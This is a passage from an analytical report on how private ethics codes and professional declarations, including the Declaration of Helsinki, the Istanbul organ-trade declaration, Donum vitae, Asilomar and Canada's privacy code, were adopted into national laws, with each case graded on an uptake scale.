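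Other critics objected to the Declaration's replacement. They said that national medical associations from 82 countries supported the Declaration, whereas regulators and drug companies had produced E6. Some feared for trial participants in poor countries, and one warned that other governments would follow the American example. Several pointed out that E6 did not cover conflicts of interest or the duty to publish results, and suggested requiring both documents. The FDA replied that other federal rules already covered conflicts of interest, that a 2007 law provided for publishing some results, and that its own definition protected participants well enough. It added that it had not written E6 into the regulation, since adopting any outside standard would bring back the problem it was trying to solve.

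The critics' best proposal was to keep both the Declaration and good clinical practice. The agency's complaint that the Declaration lacked practical detail was a reason to add good clinical practice, but not to remove the Declaration. Only the conflict with the newer versions explains the removal, and it was probably the most important reason. The timing fits, since the disputed revision came in 2000 and the agency proposed the removal in 2004. The American respondent to the survey, who had no rule to defend, also made the same complaint about the 2000 version.

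The FDA also argued that the United States was not alone, because Directive 2001/20/EC mentions the Declaration without incorporating it in its articles. This was accurate but incomplete, because Article 3 of the 2005 directive had incorporated the Declaration three years before the FDA's final rule.

The new American requirement took effect on 27 October 2008. That same month, the World Medical Association met in Seoul and adopted a revision of the Declaration that, according to the American survey reply, "largely repaired" the placebo paragraph. The FDA still did not restore its reference to the Declaration.

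The uptake scale doesn't distinguish between mentioning the Declaration to adopt it and mentioning it to remove it. The official explanation of the replacement rule names the Declaration many times in order to remove it, which would earn a 1 if the scale were applied literally. Such mentions should score 0. The old provision keeps its score of 5, with an end date added.

### How many countries require compliance

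A wider count covers national research rules, as they stood in autumn 2020, in 97 countries and territories. It excludes the European Economic Area and the UK, which were or had been subject to the EU texts already graded, and five other European countries that had joined a Council of Europe protocol on biomedical research. An online search found no research ethics document for 15 of the 97, and another five had only documents that translation software could not read, which leaves 77.

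The unit of analysis is the country, because most countries have several overlapping documents. A country counts as requiring compliance if it has at least one document instructing researchers or ethics committees to follow the Declaration or its principles. A general duty to follow "international standards" does not count, even if the same document mentions the Declaration elsewhere.

| What the country's documents do | Countries | Share of 77 |
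|---|---|---|
| Require compliance with the Declaration or its principles | 43 | 56% |
| Name the Declaration without requiring compliance | 15 | 19% |
| Do not name it | 19 | 25% |

Fifty-eight countries name the Declaration, and 43 of them require compliance. This is remarkable for a private document, but 43 is not a count of laws that would get a 4, because many of the documents are guidelines from a ministry or drug regulator, and some of those bind nobody. Many of the readings also relied on translation software, which can easily turn a "should" into a "must".

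The 43 decisions were not independent. In 23 of the countries, the duty is to follow the Declaration's "principles", usually in E6's standard sentence. Rulebooks in Cuba, Indonesia, Serbia and Ukraine copy E6 word for word. A health ministry that adopts E6 also adopts its reference to the Declaration, whether or not anyone there has thought much about it. For those countries, the more important persuasion may have happened once, when the Declaration was written into E6's first principle.

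Counting mentions of the Declaration by name can also understate uptake. *Normative framework of informed consent in clinical research* (Orzechowski, Woniak and colleagues, 2021) compared the Declaration with 21 laws, regulations and professional codes in Germany, Poland and Russia. It found that many of the rules on consent adopt the Declaration's ethical foundations without naming it, though the details vary. When a participant cannot sign and consents aloud, Germany and Russia require one witness and Poland requires two. Under the Declaration and the German and Polish rules, researchers must seek the agreement of a child who is able to give it, in addition to the parent's consent. The Russian rules require only the consent of a parent or other representative.

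These unnamed borrowings would be only candidates for a 2, because the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which American judges set out in the trial of Nazi doctors, already made voluntary consent its first principle. Orzechowski and colleagues point out that the codes of medical ethics in all three countries include the Declaration, which a search of statutes would miss. They argue that this makes the Declaration binding on doctors, so it can matter in a disciplinary case even where no statute mentions it.

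### What drug regulators say

Starting in November 2012, Skierka and Michels tried to survey 103 drug authorities about the Declaration of Helsinki and reached 93. Forty-two replied and 32 completed the questionnaire. Of those 32, 30 chose the answer "The Declaration of Helsinki is relevant". The other two were Canada, which said it had not adopted the Declaration, and the United States.

Of the 32 authorities that gave a usable answer, 30 (94%) considered the Declaration relevant, but another 61 were reached and gave no usable answer. The share among all 93 could therefore be anywhere from 32%, if none of those 61 considered it relevant, to 98%, if all of them did. The survey cannot narrow this range because authorities that follow the Declaration had more reason to fill in a questionnaire about it.

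An authority could decline to answer without rejecting the Declaration. Of the ten that declined, six, including those of Singapore, Switzerland and Vietnam, said they were the wrong body to ask. Three others pointed to their ethics committees, and Australia's gave no reason. By 2020, Australia, Singapore, Switzerland and Vietnam all had documents instructing researchers to follow the Declaration or its principles.

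The ambiguity of "relevant" is a bigger problem than the missing replies. The question asked whether the authority was "bound" by the Declaration or followed other guidelines, but the available answer was only that the Declaration was relevant. An official could tick it because national law required compliance, because reviewers kept a copy, or because E6 mentions the Declaration, so the answer could correspond to any score from 0 to 5 on the uptake scale. Austria ticked "relevant" but is also reported as not bound. Chile, Japan, Saudi Arabia and Senegal also ticked it, although their national documents did not name the Declaration in 2020.

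Regulatory authorities agreed that the Declaration was important but disagreed about placebos. According to Skierka and Michels, twenty authorities required placebo controls in some circumstances, while nine always required a comparison with standard treatment. Asked what would count as a compelling methodological reason for a placebo, four cited the need to show that a trial can detect an effective drug. Botswana and Uganda cited the high price of the existing treatment, which is an economic reason rather than a methodological one. Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Zimbabwe said that nothing would justify a placebo if an effective treatment existed. Because the Declaration's passage on placebos can be interpreted so differently, a law that requires compliance with it leaves most of the decision to whoever applies it.

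### Laws tied to old versions

The same survey asked which version each authority followed. Skierka and Michels report that 22 authorities followed the latest version, then the 2008 text. Nineteen of them ticked that version, and three chose "other". Germany also appears under the 1996 version, and Senegal ticked every version on the list.

Eight of the 22 were the European Medicines Agency and the regulators of seven countries then in the EU, among them Ireland, the Netherlands and the UK. EU law at the time still specified the 1996 version. Only Germany and the Czech Republic mentioned that version, and Germany explained that Article 3 of the 2005 directive refers to it. The others may have misread the question as asking which version they respected. They may also have been using the newer text, since the 1996 version allows a placebo only where no proven treatment exists, and most of these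 regulators said they accepted placebos more widely. Either way, the version named in a law is poor evidence of the version its regulator uses, and vice versa. Cuba said it followed the latest version, although its clinical practice rules required compliance with the 1996 one.

All three EU texts cited versions of the Declaration that had already been replaced. The 2001 directive cited the 1996 version six months after the association had replaced it, and the 2014 regulation cited the 2008 version six months after the 2013 revision. Slow lawmaking is enough to explain both, since the drafts were older than the revisions. It does not explain the 2005 directive, which cited an outdated version when the newer one was more than four years old. The drafters may have wanted to stay out of the placebo dispute, but only the drafting files could confirm that.

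Countries outside Europe handle revision in different ways. Besides the 23 that refer to principles, 20 of the 43 countries that require compliance refer to the Declaration itself:

| Version required | Countries |
|---|---|
| The current one, whatever it is | 8, including Argentina, India and Peru |
| No version stated | 8, including Ghana and Switzerland |
| A fixed version | 4: Cuba (1996), South Africa (2004), Tanzania and Uganda (2013) |

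All four fixed references cite versions older than the 2024 revision, unless the countries concerned have since amended them. The eight dynamic references presumably now refer to the 2024 text. Where a rule states no version, a court would have to decide whether it means the Declaration as it stood when the rule was made or as it stands now.

The Declaration shows why a coder has to record which version a law draws on and when that law stops applying. The 2005 directive draws on an earlier version, so comparing it with the 2013 text would make it look stricter on placebos than its source. A count of laws in force today would omit the American regulation, the clearest case in the Declaration's history of a law reproducing the full text.

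The effect of revision on uptake is harder to judge. If the Declaration had never been revised after 1964, it would have no rule on independent committees and would probably have lost its authority long ago. But every revision gives governments that have adopted the text a reason to reconsider, and they may object to the changes. A society that wants its document to stay in law could put the duties that legislators cite into a short, stable core and disputed matters, such as placebos, into a separate text. With that split, the FDA could have rejected paragraph 29 without dropping the rest of the Declaration.

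## Organ trade, brain death, embryo and gene research

The Declaration of Istanbul, a 2008 statement by transplant and kidney specialists against the organ trade, is now split in this way. Its custodians kept a short list of principles in the 2018 edition and moved the practical proposals into a companion article, *Strengthening Global Efforts to Combat Organ Trafficking and Transplant Tourism* (Martin, Van Assche and colleagues, 2019). More than 200 people and organisations commented on the draft principles, but only 27 of them commented on the draft article, partly because it was much longer.

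The Declaration of Istanbul's effect on national law is harder to determine than the Declaration of Helsinki's, because governments were already banning the organ trade when specialists met to draft the Istanbul text.

### The Declaration of Istanbul

The Transplantation Society and the International Society of Nephrology held a summit in Istanbul from 30 April to 2 May 2008. The participants adopted *The declaration of Istanbul on organ trafficking and transplant tourism* (2008), which opens with reports of people trafficked for their organs and of patients from rich countries who travel abroad to buy organs from the poor.

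Most governments had acted long before the Declaration. *Ending the organ trade* traces the 1984 US ban to a struck-off Virginia doctor's plan to buy kidneys from living sellers. In 1991 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) endorsed principles that called on every country to ban organ sales. Amahazion (2015), in *Human Rights, Epistemic Communities, and World Culture*, lists 103 countries and territories with a ban. Ninety of them had passed it by the end of 2007, so the Declaration could have influenced at most 13 of these first bans.

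The pace of first bans also changed little. By Amahazion's dates, 18 countries and territories passed their first ban from 2000 to 2007, or 2.3 a year, and 13 did from 2008 to 2013, or 2.2 a year. Fewer were left to act in the second period, so a fairer measure is the hazard, the yearly rate of first bans among those on the list that still had none. It rose from about 4.6% to 6.5%, but with so few events, a rise of that size could easily be chance. Counting first bans also leaves out changes to existing laws, which the Declaration may have led governments to toughen.

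Israel is a popular but poor example of the Declaration's success. Its parliament passed its transplant law on 24 March 2008, five weeks before the summit opened, and the health ministry had been trying to get one since 2003, according to *How did organ donation in Israel become a club membership model?* The claim in *Emergence of an Israel faith-based community organization facilitating live donor kidney transplantation* that Israel's sanctions resulted from the adoption of the Istanbul principles therefore fails the hoop test.

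The Philippines is a much better candidate. Foreigners received 528 transplants there in 2007, up from 40 in 2002. On 29 May 2008, 27 days after the summit closed, the health secretary banned foreigners from receiving organs from unrelated living Filipino donors. According to *The declaration of Istanbul in the Philippines* (de Castro, 2013), the ban came after the president and the secretary had learned what the Declaration and the WHO's guidelines contained. Such transplants fell to three in 2009 and two in 2010.

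Even here, the policy was already partly in place. The government had earlier tried to cap foreigners at 10% of recipients, a limit that several hospitals grossly violated. Amahazion dates an earlier order against transplant tourism to the run-up to the summit. De Castro cites a news story about exemptions from the ban that was dated 20 May, nine days before the order that supposedly created the ban. The Declaration may have reinforced a decision that officials had already made.

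The order gets a doubtful 2. Its ban on payment doesn't count, because the WHO had asked for one in 1991. Its exclusion of foreigners is closer to the Declaration's concept of transplant tourism, which includes travel that uses up a country's capacity to treat its own patients. Spain probably gets a 1. Amahazion reports that Spain specifically mentioned the Declaration when it changed its penal code. Moya Guillem (2017), in *La repercusión del “Modelo Español” de trasplantes*, dates the change to an act of June 2010, which made organ trafficking a crime there for the first time.

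Text matching would mislead a researcher here, because the Declaration's definition of organ trafficking repeats a long run of words from the UN's 2000 protocol on human trafficking, including "the threat or use of force or other forms of coercion". The same words in a national law most likely come from the protocol, which is a binding treaty, rather than from the Declaration.

The George Institute for Global Health's *Barriers and facilitators to the Implementation of the Declaration of Istanbul* (2023) compares the Declaration with the laws of India, Egypt, the Philippines, Costa Rica, Pakistan and Colombia. It finds that several key provisions of these laws predate the Declaration and that amendments followed both of its editions. None of the six countries defines transplant tourism, probably the Declaration's most distinctive concept. The Declaration's custodians commissioned the study,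 which makes this unflattering finding easier to believe.

The people behind the Declaration probably influenced legislation more than its text did. Efrat (2013), in *The politics of combating the organ trade*, credits the Israeli and Pakistani bans to campaigning by local doctors, media coverage and support from the international medical community. Amahazion (2016), in *Epistemic Communities, Human Rights, and the Global Diffusion of Legislation against the Organ Trade*, makes a similar argument from interviews about transplant professionals worldwide, who helped write model laws as well as declarations. Amahazion's earlier statistical study of 127 countries found that those with more human rights commitments banned the trade sooner. None of its variables measures the Declaration, so it can't separate the effect of the text from that of the movement that produced it.

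That movement had limits too. Efrat's *Combating the kidney commerce* (2013) concludes that neither Israel nor Pakistan fully enforced its ban.

### Brain death

In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors treat a patient as dead if the patient is in an irreversible coma, meaning that the brain has permanently stopped working. Ventilators had made the question urgent because they can keep such a patient's heart beating. Doctors could not tell from a legal definition of death based on breathing and heartbeat when they could switch off the ventilator or remove organs for transplant.

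US states began to legislate separately, starting with Kansas in 1970. *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death* describes a growing patchwork of state laws after the Harvard report. A presidential commission tried to make these laws consistent, which led to the Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1981, a model statute that has no force until a state adopts it. The act counts a person as dead after the irreversible loss either of circulation and breathing or of "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". All fifty states now have some form of it, though *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* finds significant differences between the state versions. New Jersey, for example, lets people with a religious objection keep the older heart-and-lung definition.

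The model act is a state document because the commission was a federal body and the states appoint the lawyers who draft uniform laws. It adopted the Harvard committee's concept but not its tests. Neurologists quoted in *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies* say the drafters "chose not to specify clinical criteria". The act requires only that doctors follow "accepted medical standards". The Harvard report therefore gets a 2.

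The evidence that the Harvard report caused the state laws is good but incomplete. The laws came soon after the report and adopted its central idea. But French neurologists had described the same condition in 1959, and any state with ventilators in its hospitals would have had to face the problem eventually. The report most likely gave legislators an answer they could borrow from a respected source.

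Leaving the tests to doctors worked until someone asked a court which standards were accepted. In 2015 the Supreme Court of Nevada heard the case of a patient named Aden Hailu. Pickering (2015), writing for the court, framed the issue as whether the neurologists' guidelines counted as "accepted medical standards" under the state's version of the act. The court reversed the lower court's decision and sent the case back.

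Nevada's legislature settled the matter two years later by naming the guidelines. The bill's first version, the Nevada Legislature's *Nevada 2017 AB424 Introduced* (2017), made a static reference, requiring doctors to use the guideline for adults that the American Academy of Neurology, a professional society, had published on 8 June 2010. The amended version, *Nevada 2017 AB424 Engrossed* (2017), added later revisions approved by the academy and a separate guideline for children. The Senate passed the bill 21–0, and the governor signed it on 2 June 2017, according to Plural Policy's *AB 424* (2017).

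The statute in force, reproduced in FindLaw's *Nevada Revised Statutes Title 40. Public Health and Safety § 451.007*, keeps the dynamic reference and clearly scores 4. *Role of Clinical and Multimodality Neuroimaging in the Evaluation of Brain Death* notes that the academy issued its latest update in 2023. The new tests presumably became binding in Nevada without a vote. Congress's use of the drug compendium raises the same delegation problem.

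When a statute cites a document by title and date, the document's influence is hardly in doubt. It is less clear why Nevada acted and other states did not, since all of them had access to the same 2010 guideline. The court case is the obvious difference. Valley Health System (2017), a hospital group, says that it led the push for the law and that Nevada was the first state to formally adopt the academy's standards. The group may be overstating its role, but hospitals did have the most to gain from a clear rule.

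The amendment may not have ended the argument. *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies* contends that neuroscience findings create legal problems for how doctors now diagnose brain death. Nevada's law specifies which tests to use but still defines death as the loss of all functions of the entire brain, so a family could argue that a patient who met the guideline's tests did not meet the legal definition.

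### *Donum vitae* and Italy's law on assisted reproduction

In 1987 the Vatican's office for doctrine issued *Donum vitae*, an instruction on embryos and assisted reproduction. It holds that an embryo deserves to be respected as a person from conception, and that a child should be conceived only through sex between a married couple. Its last part specifies which practices civil law should prohibit, so it is unusually easy to compare with a statute.

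Italy had no statute on assisted reproduction until February 2004, when Parliament passed Law 40. *20 Years Since the Enactment of Italian Law No. 40/2004* says that the law "adhered closely to Catholic ethical principles", and for the prohibitions that is fair:

| Practice | *Donum vitae* | Law 40 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on embryos | Asks legislators for a ban | Banned, except to protect the embryo itself |
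| Donor eggs or sperm | Asks for a ban | Banned |
| Frozen embryos | Asks for a ban on embryo banks | Freezing banned |
| Insemination after a partner's death | Asks for a ban | Excluded, because both partners must be alive |
| Surrogacy | Asks for a ban | Banned |
| Fertilisation outside the body with a couple's own eggs and sperm | Condemns it, but does not list it among the bans | Allowed for infertile couples |
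| Unmarried couples | Accepts only marriage | Allowed if they live together |
| More than three embryos per cycle | Gives no number | Banned |

Law 40 included almost everything that the Vatican had asked of legislators in its instruction. But on the question that mattered most to prospective parents, it departed from Catholic teaching by allowing fertilisation outside the body, which the Vatican prohibited.

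The grade is 2. Each ban could have come from another source, and a country could reasonably prohibit surrogacy without any church influence. The combination of bans is more distinctive, though not unique. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 had already banned egg donation and limited the number of embryos to three. *Donum vitae* does not contain the three-embryo limit, so the Italian drafters evidently had at least one other source, plausibly the German act.

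Comparative research has focused more on Catholic populations than on Catholic documents. Amahazion's study of organ-trade bans measured whether most of a country's people were Catholic. The correlation with having a ban was 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Amahazion also cites two studies, by Mathias and by McGann and Sandholtz, that found Catholic countries more likely to abolish the death penalty. These results do not show that legislators used a particular text. Riezzo, Neri and colleagues (2016), in *Italian law on medically assisted reproduction*, place Italy at the most conservative end of the European range. *Donum vitae* alone does not explain this position, because it reached every Catholic country in the same year.

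Within a year, opponents tried to repeal much of the law. *The New Italian Guidelines for Assisted Reproduction Technologies (ART)* recounts how the Constitutional Court refused a referendum on the whole act but allowed four narrower questions, which went to a vote on 12 and 13 June 2005. Turnout fell below the required 50%, so the result did not count. Italy's bishops had urged voters to stay at home, which is direct evidence that the church worked to keep the law but does not show that its document shaped the wording.

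After the referendum failed, litigation led the court to strike down the three-embryo limit in 2009 and the ban on donor insemination in 2014. *The Evolution of Legislation in the Field of Medically Assisted Reproduction* adds that the court repeatedly objected to denying infertile couples genetic testing of embryos. Riezzo and colleagues wrote in 2016 that little remained of Law 40. Of the two rules struck down, only the donor ban has a counterpart in *Donum vitae*. Its entry in a database of uptake therefore needs an end date of 2014, while the entry for the surrogacy ban does not need an end date.

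### The 1975 Asilomar conference

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1974 a group of researchers published a letter asking colleagues to pause two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one involved putting genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into self-replicating DNA, and the other involved joining self-replicating DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer.

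The following year, scientists, lawyers, doctors and journalists met at Asilomar in California and partly lifted the pause. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they agreed that researchers should plan containment into every experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk. They also sorted experiments into classes, each with its own level of containment. Laboratories could apply this classification directly, which isn't true of most declarations.

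Research funding gave these recommendations a way into government policy. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, funded much of the country's biology research and had already set up a committee to advise it on recombinant DNA. In June 1976, 16 months after the conference, it issued research guidelines that *Asilomar Goes Underground* describes as based largely on the Asilomar discussions.

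The NIH could make compliance with its guidelines on recombinant research a condition of its grants. A university that accepts the money agrees to follow them and may lose the grant if it doesn't. The agency can extend the condition to all of the university's recombinant research, whoever pays for it. But the guidelines don't bind a company that funds its own research and never applies for a grant, even if it runs the same risky experiment as a grant-funded laboratory.

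A city can close this gap because its ordinances apply to everyone within its limits. Ann Arbor, Michigan, was the first to try to regulate the research. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, had the loudest debate. Its 1977 ordinance required all laboratories in the city to follow the NIH guidelines, however they were funded, and added local requirements.

Asilomar scores a conditional 2 for its uptake in the NIH guidelines, which adopted its idea of graded containment but bound only those who accepted NIH funding. The Cambridge ordinance scores a 4 for its uptake of the guidelines, which are a state document, and a 2 for Asilomar. It took up Asilomar's ideas through the guidelines, so the two adoptions of Asilomar are not independent.

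The evidence of causation is strong for the guidelines because the timing was tight, the containment scheme was specific, and the NIH was waiting for expert advice. But some of the advice came from elsewhere. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) shows that the European Molecular Biology Organization, a scientists' association, played a key part in guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic.

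Cambridge had a different motive. *Asilomar Goes Underground* argues that the city treated recombinant DNA as a matter of urban public health, whereas the scientists and the NIH had treated it as a matter of national research policy. The councillors acted because they did not want to leave the matter to scientists, which shows that people can write a document's ideas into binding law even when they distrust its authors.

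### Speed, strength and durability

| Document | Time to legal effect | Highest grade | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of Istanbul | 27 days, to the Philippine order | 2, doubtful | Transplants to foreigners still rare in 2011 |
| Harvard report | 2 years, to the Kansas law | 2 | Every state has a version of the 1981 model act |
| Neurologists' 2010 guideline | 7 years, to Nevada's law | 4, dynamic | The reference follows each revision |
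| *Donum vitae* | 17 years, to Law 40 | 2 | Court struck down the donor ban in 2014 |
| Asilomar recommendations | 16 months, to the NIH guidelines | 2 | The guidelines remain in force, much amended |

Speed depended largely on who had to act. A health secretary and a research agency acted within 16 months because neither needed a vote in a legislature. Legislatures took longer: two years in Kansas for brain death, seven in Nevada for the guideline and 17 in Italy for Law 40. In the two quickest cases, officials had also started work in the area before the document appeared, which explains some of the speed.

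The neurologists' guideline is the only one of the five documents that clearly scores a 4, although it was neither the most famous nor the most morally ambitious. Legislators had defined death but deliberately left the tests to doctors, so when a court asked which tests to use, it could cite the guideline. *Donum vitae* also gave legislators specific instructions, but these were prohibitions that a parliament could easily write without citing anyone.

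Durability has more to do with opponents than with the grade. Law 40 stopped particular couples from having treatment they wanted and offered no exemption, so they had to travel abroad or sue. Brain death also offends some people's deepest beliefs, but New Jersey exempts religious objectors, so they don't have to overturn the law to avoid it.

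## Privacy codes that became law

No church document seems to have influenced privacy law as much as *Donum vitae* influenced Italy's law on embryos. Article 91 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest. It lets churches that already had comprehensive data rules keep those rules if they bring them into line with the regulation, but it adopts none of the rules' content. The private texts that did influence privacy law came from a standards body, a children's charity and groups of web engineers.

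### How a voluntary code became Schedule 1

By 1981, two international models existed for protecting personal data. The OECD's guidelines recommended eight principles but did not require legislation, while a Council of Europe convention required its members to put similar principles into national law. Décary (2004), writing for Canada's Federal Court of Appeal in *Englander v. Telus*, describes how the same disagreement over legislation reached Canada. Most industries there thought a privacy statute would be bad for business. In the early 1990s, someone suggested that the Canadian Standards Association write a standard based on the OECD guidelines.

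The association's members included consumers, businesses, unions, professional associations and both levels of government, so officials had a say in the code but did not control it. Its committee drafted the text between 1993 and 1995. The association's rules required "substantial agreement", meaning much more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity. The association adopted the code in September 1995 and published it in March 1996.

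The ten principles cover the OECD's eight in different words and a different order. The committee created the two extra principles by separating consent from the OECD principle on limiting collection, and the right to challenge an organisation's compliance from the one on individual participation.

In 1994 the industry minister set up a council to advise on the "information highway". Consumer groups, privacy commissioners and campaigners wanted legislation. Most businesses replied that they could regulate themselves under the association's standard. In 1995 the council recommended a flexible law based on that standard, which gave campaigners a statute and businesses rules they had already negotiated. After a consultation in 1998, the government decided that the law had to be based on the standard because every clause had been negotiated. Redrafting a clause would have risked reopening the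 bargain.

Décary takes this history, often word for word, from a 2001 guide to the act by Perrin, Black, Flaherty and Rankin, so the guide and the judgment count as one source. According to the guide, the industries that had helped write the code fully supported copying it intact, to "the great bewilderment of privacy experts and legal scholars everywhere".

Canada would probably have passed some privacy law without the code. A 1995 EU directive restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection, and the European Commission later accepted the Canadian act as adequate. But Parliament did not have to use the code's wording. Alberta and British Columbia had the same code available when they passed their own privacy statutes in 2003, but wrote those statutes in ordinary legislative language.

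### What the act overrode

Parliament copied only Part 4 of the code, which contains the principles and their commentary. It left out the code's definition of consent and a clause that let organisations adapt the commentary to their own circumstances. The body of the act then corrected the parts that would not work as law:

| Subject | The code | The act |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions to consent | "Except where inappropriate", with a note giving loose examples | Overrides the note with a closed list |
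| "Should" | Best practice, often treated as necessary | A recommendation, though people can complain if a company ignores it |
| Purposes | The organisation must identify them | A reasonable person must also consider them appropriate |
| Enforcement | None, unless an organisation adopts the code | Complaints to the Privacy Commissioner, then a court hearing on most principles |

The version of the act that Décary quotes allowed court hearings on only one clause of the first principle, about accountability, and none on the tenth, about challenging compliance. Parliament also softened the bill's stated purpose. An early version mentioned only personal privacy, according to a book by the law professor Michael Geist that Décary cites, but the final one also recognises that organisations need to use personal data.

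It is less clear whether Parliament made any of the code's clauses stricter. Décary calls Schedule 1 "an exact replica" of Part 4, but six clauses in the Government of Canada's schedule have "shall" where an unofficial online copy of the Canadian Standards Association's code has "should". The court may have missed the changes, or the copy may come from a different version of the code. Until somebody checks a printed original, the six verbs are only weak evidence that Parliament turned recommendations into duties.

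The code scored 5 because Canadian law copied its text. That copy does not change when the code is revised, so in 2026 the law still uses newsmagazine subscribers as an example when explaining sensitive information.

### The cost of enacting a negotiated text

Telus, a telephone company, listed new customers in its directory unless they paid $2 a month for an unpublished number. Mathew Englander complained that these customers had not validly consented to the listing and that the fee was unlawful. The Privacy Commissioner and then the Federal Court dismissed the complaint, and the court ordered Englander to pay nearly $12,000 in costs.

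The appeal court agreed with Englander about consent. Telus staff asked new customers how they wanted to appear in the directory, but discussed ways to stay out of it only with those who raised the subject. The court held that consent is not informed if people don't know they can refuse. Telus had not told new customers that it would also use their details in an online directory, on a CD-ROM and in files for other publishers.

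The court reached this result using a text that sometimes offered "little, if any guidance at all". The schedule requires consent "except where inappropriate" without defining "inappropriate". Under the schedule, companies are to consider how sensitive the information is, but any information can be sensitive in some context. Décary concluded that the schedule "does not lend itself to typical rigorous construction" and that flexibility, common sense and pragmatism were better guides.

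The two courts reached opposite results from the same clauses. The first judge reasoned that telephone companies had always published directories, so customers expected to be listed, and anyone who cared about privacy could ask. The appeal judges thought the company should have told its customers. They also said clause 4.2.3 "clearly" put a burden on companies to explain their purposes when collecting data. But that clause uses "should", which the act defines as a recommendation. The ruling did not depend on this reading, since under another clause companies "shall" make a reasonable effort to inform people.

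Judges disagree about well-drafted statutes too, so one case can't show how much of the trouble came from the code's style. But the 2001 guide suggests a link. It says the committee put the exceptions to consent in a note partly because members found it so hard to agree on a text. Vague wording helped produce the consensus that made the code attractive to Parliament, but it left judges to settle the unresolved questions.

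### Bill C-36

In June 2026 Canada's government introduced Bill C-36, which would replace the privacy part of the act with the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026), a law firm bulletin, describes it as the third attempt in six years, after bills introduced in 2020 and 2022 died in Parliament.

The bill would keep the substance of most of the principles but not the code's wording. Fasken says the bill codifies the existing principles and the Privacy Commissioner's guidance, with some ideas from the GDPR and Quebec law. Consent would remain the main basis for using personal data, with broader exceptions. The law firm Osler finds that the duties to identify purposes and limit collection would move from the schedule into the body of the act.

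Bill C-36 would drop the requirement to collect information by "fair and lawful means". According to the schedule, that phrase is meant to stop organisations from misleading people about why they collect data. The loss may be smaller than it looks, because the bill would invalidate consent that a company gets by deception (Gittens, Promislow and colleagues, 2026, *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform*). But that rule would not help where the company doesn't need consent.

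If the bill passes, the code's grade of 5 will get an end date. The new statute would probably score a 2, and its drafters would have taken the principles from the old act at least as much as from the code. Private codes could also regain some legal effect, because the bill lets a new regulator approve codes of practice. Following an approved code could help a company meet its duty to reduce the risks of sending data abroad, so that code might receive a conditional 4.

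None of this is close to taking effect. In July, the bill was at second reading and had not yet been debated (Parliament of Canada, *C-36*, 2026). Its fate depended on the autumn session, according to Rijo (2026) in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*. The new regulator also depends on a separate online harms bill, C-34, which was still waiting for committee hearings in November. Geist (2026) expects no substantive privacy reform until 2030 or later.

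### Children's design codes

Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the UK's House of Lords, founded the NGO 5Rights. It promoted five rights for children online: to remove what they have posted, to know who holds their data and why, to safety and support, to informed and conscious use, and to digital literacy.

Kidron then led the amendment that became section 123 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018. The section requires the Information Commissioner, the privacy regulator, to write a code of design standards for online services "likely to be accessed by children". The code has 15 standards and took effect in September 2020, with a year for companies to adapt. The courts and the Commissioner must take the code into account where it is relevant, but breaking it is not unlawful in itself.

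The five rights get a 2. The code's rules on transparency resemble the right to know, and its limits on "nudge techniques", designs that steer children towards weaker privacy, resemble the right to conscious use. Kidron probably influenced the code more than the document did, because as a legislator who ran the campaign, she could have proposed the same amendment without publishing a list of rights.

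California's legislature passed its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022, with 5Rights as one of the bill's official backers. The act's findings suggest that businesses look to the UK code for guidance, and some of the act's wording is very close to the code's. Both texts require a service to give children high-privacy settings by default unless it can "demonstrate a compelling reason" for a different setting, with the child's best interests in mind. That match is enough for a 3, but California copied the UK regulator's document, so the original five rights again get a 2.

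NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, sued to stop the Californian version in December 2022. A federal court blocked the act in September 2023, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. In August 2024 an appeals court upheld the block on one central requirement, that companies assess and report the risk of exposing children to harmful content, and sent most of the rest back to the lower court for closer analysis. The lower court blocked the whole act again in March 2025, and California appealed.

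The UK code was by then in its fifth year. The difference is weak evidence of how well either text was written, because UK courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament on free-speech grounds.

### Two browser signals

Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control are useful to compare because they work in almost the same way technically. When either is switched on, the browser adds a short line to each request it sends to a website, asking the site to respect the user's privacy.

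| | Do Not Track | Global Privacy Control |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 2011, in Firefox | October 2020 |
| Line the browser sends | DNT: 1 | Sec-GPC: 1 |
| What it asks for | No tracking | No sale or sharing of personal data |
| US law at launch | No general right to opt out | A right to opt out of sales in California |

The World Wide Web Consortium, which writes web standards, set up a working group on Do Not Track in 2011. Advertisers and privacy campaigners could not agree on what counted as tracking or what a company had to stop doing. In 2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the Do Not Track signal by default, and advertisers argued that the signal no longer reflected a choice by the user. Their main self-regulatory alliance left the group in 2013. The group closed in 2019 without finishing a standard.

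Since 2014, California law has required websites to disclose how they respond to the Do Not Track signal, but a site can comply by saying that it ignores the signal. Do Not Track receives a grade of 2 because it became law with a much weaker duty than the engineers wanted.

A California regulation that took effect in August 2020 required businesses to treat a "global privacy control" set in a browser as a valid request not to sell the user's data. Two months later, a coalition of publishers, browser makers and campaigners announced the Global Privacy Control specification, which seems to have taken its name from the regulation. The regulation can't count as uptake of the specification, because the specification did not exist when the regulation took effect.

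Later developments can count as uptake. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by California's attorney general, who accused it of ignoring the Global Privacy Control signal, among other things. Colorado requires companies to honour the opt-out signals on an official list, and Global Privacy Control was the only one on the list when it was published. Colorado's rule scores a 4 because a company has to consult the specification to know which signal to obey. Connecticut, Texas and several other states also require companies to honour opt-out signals, but don't rely on a list like Colorado's. In 2025 California passed a law that requires browsers to offer an opt-out signal from January 2027.

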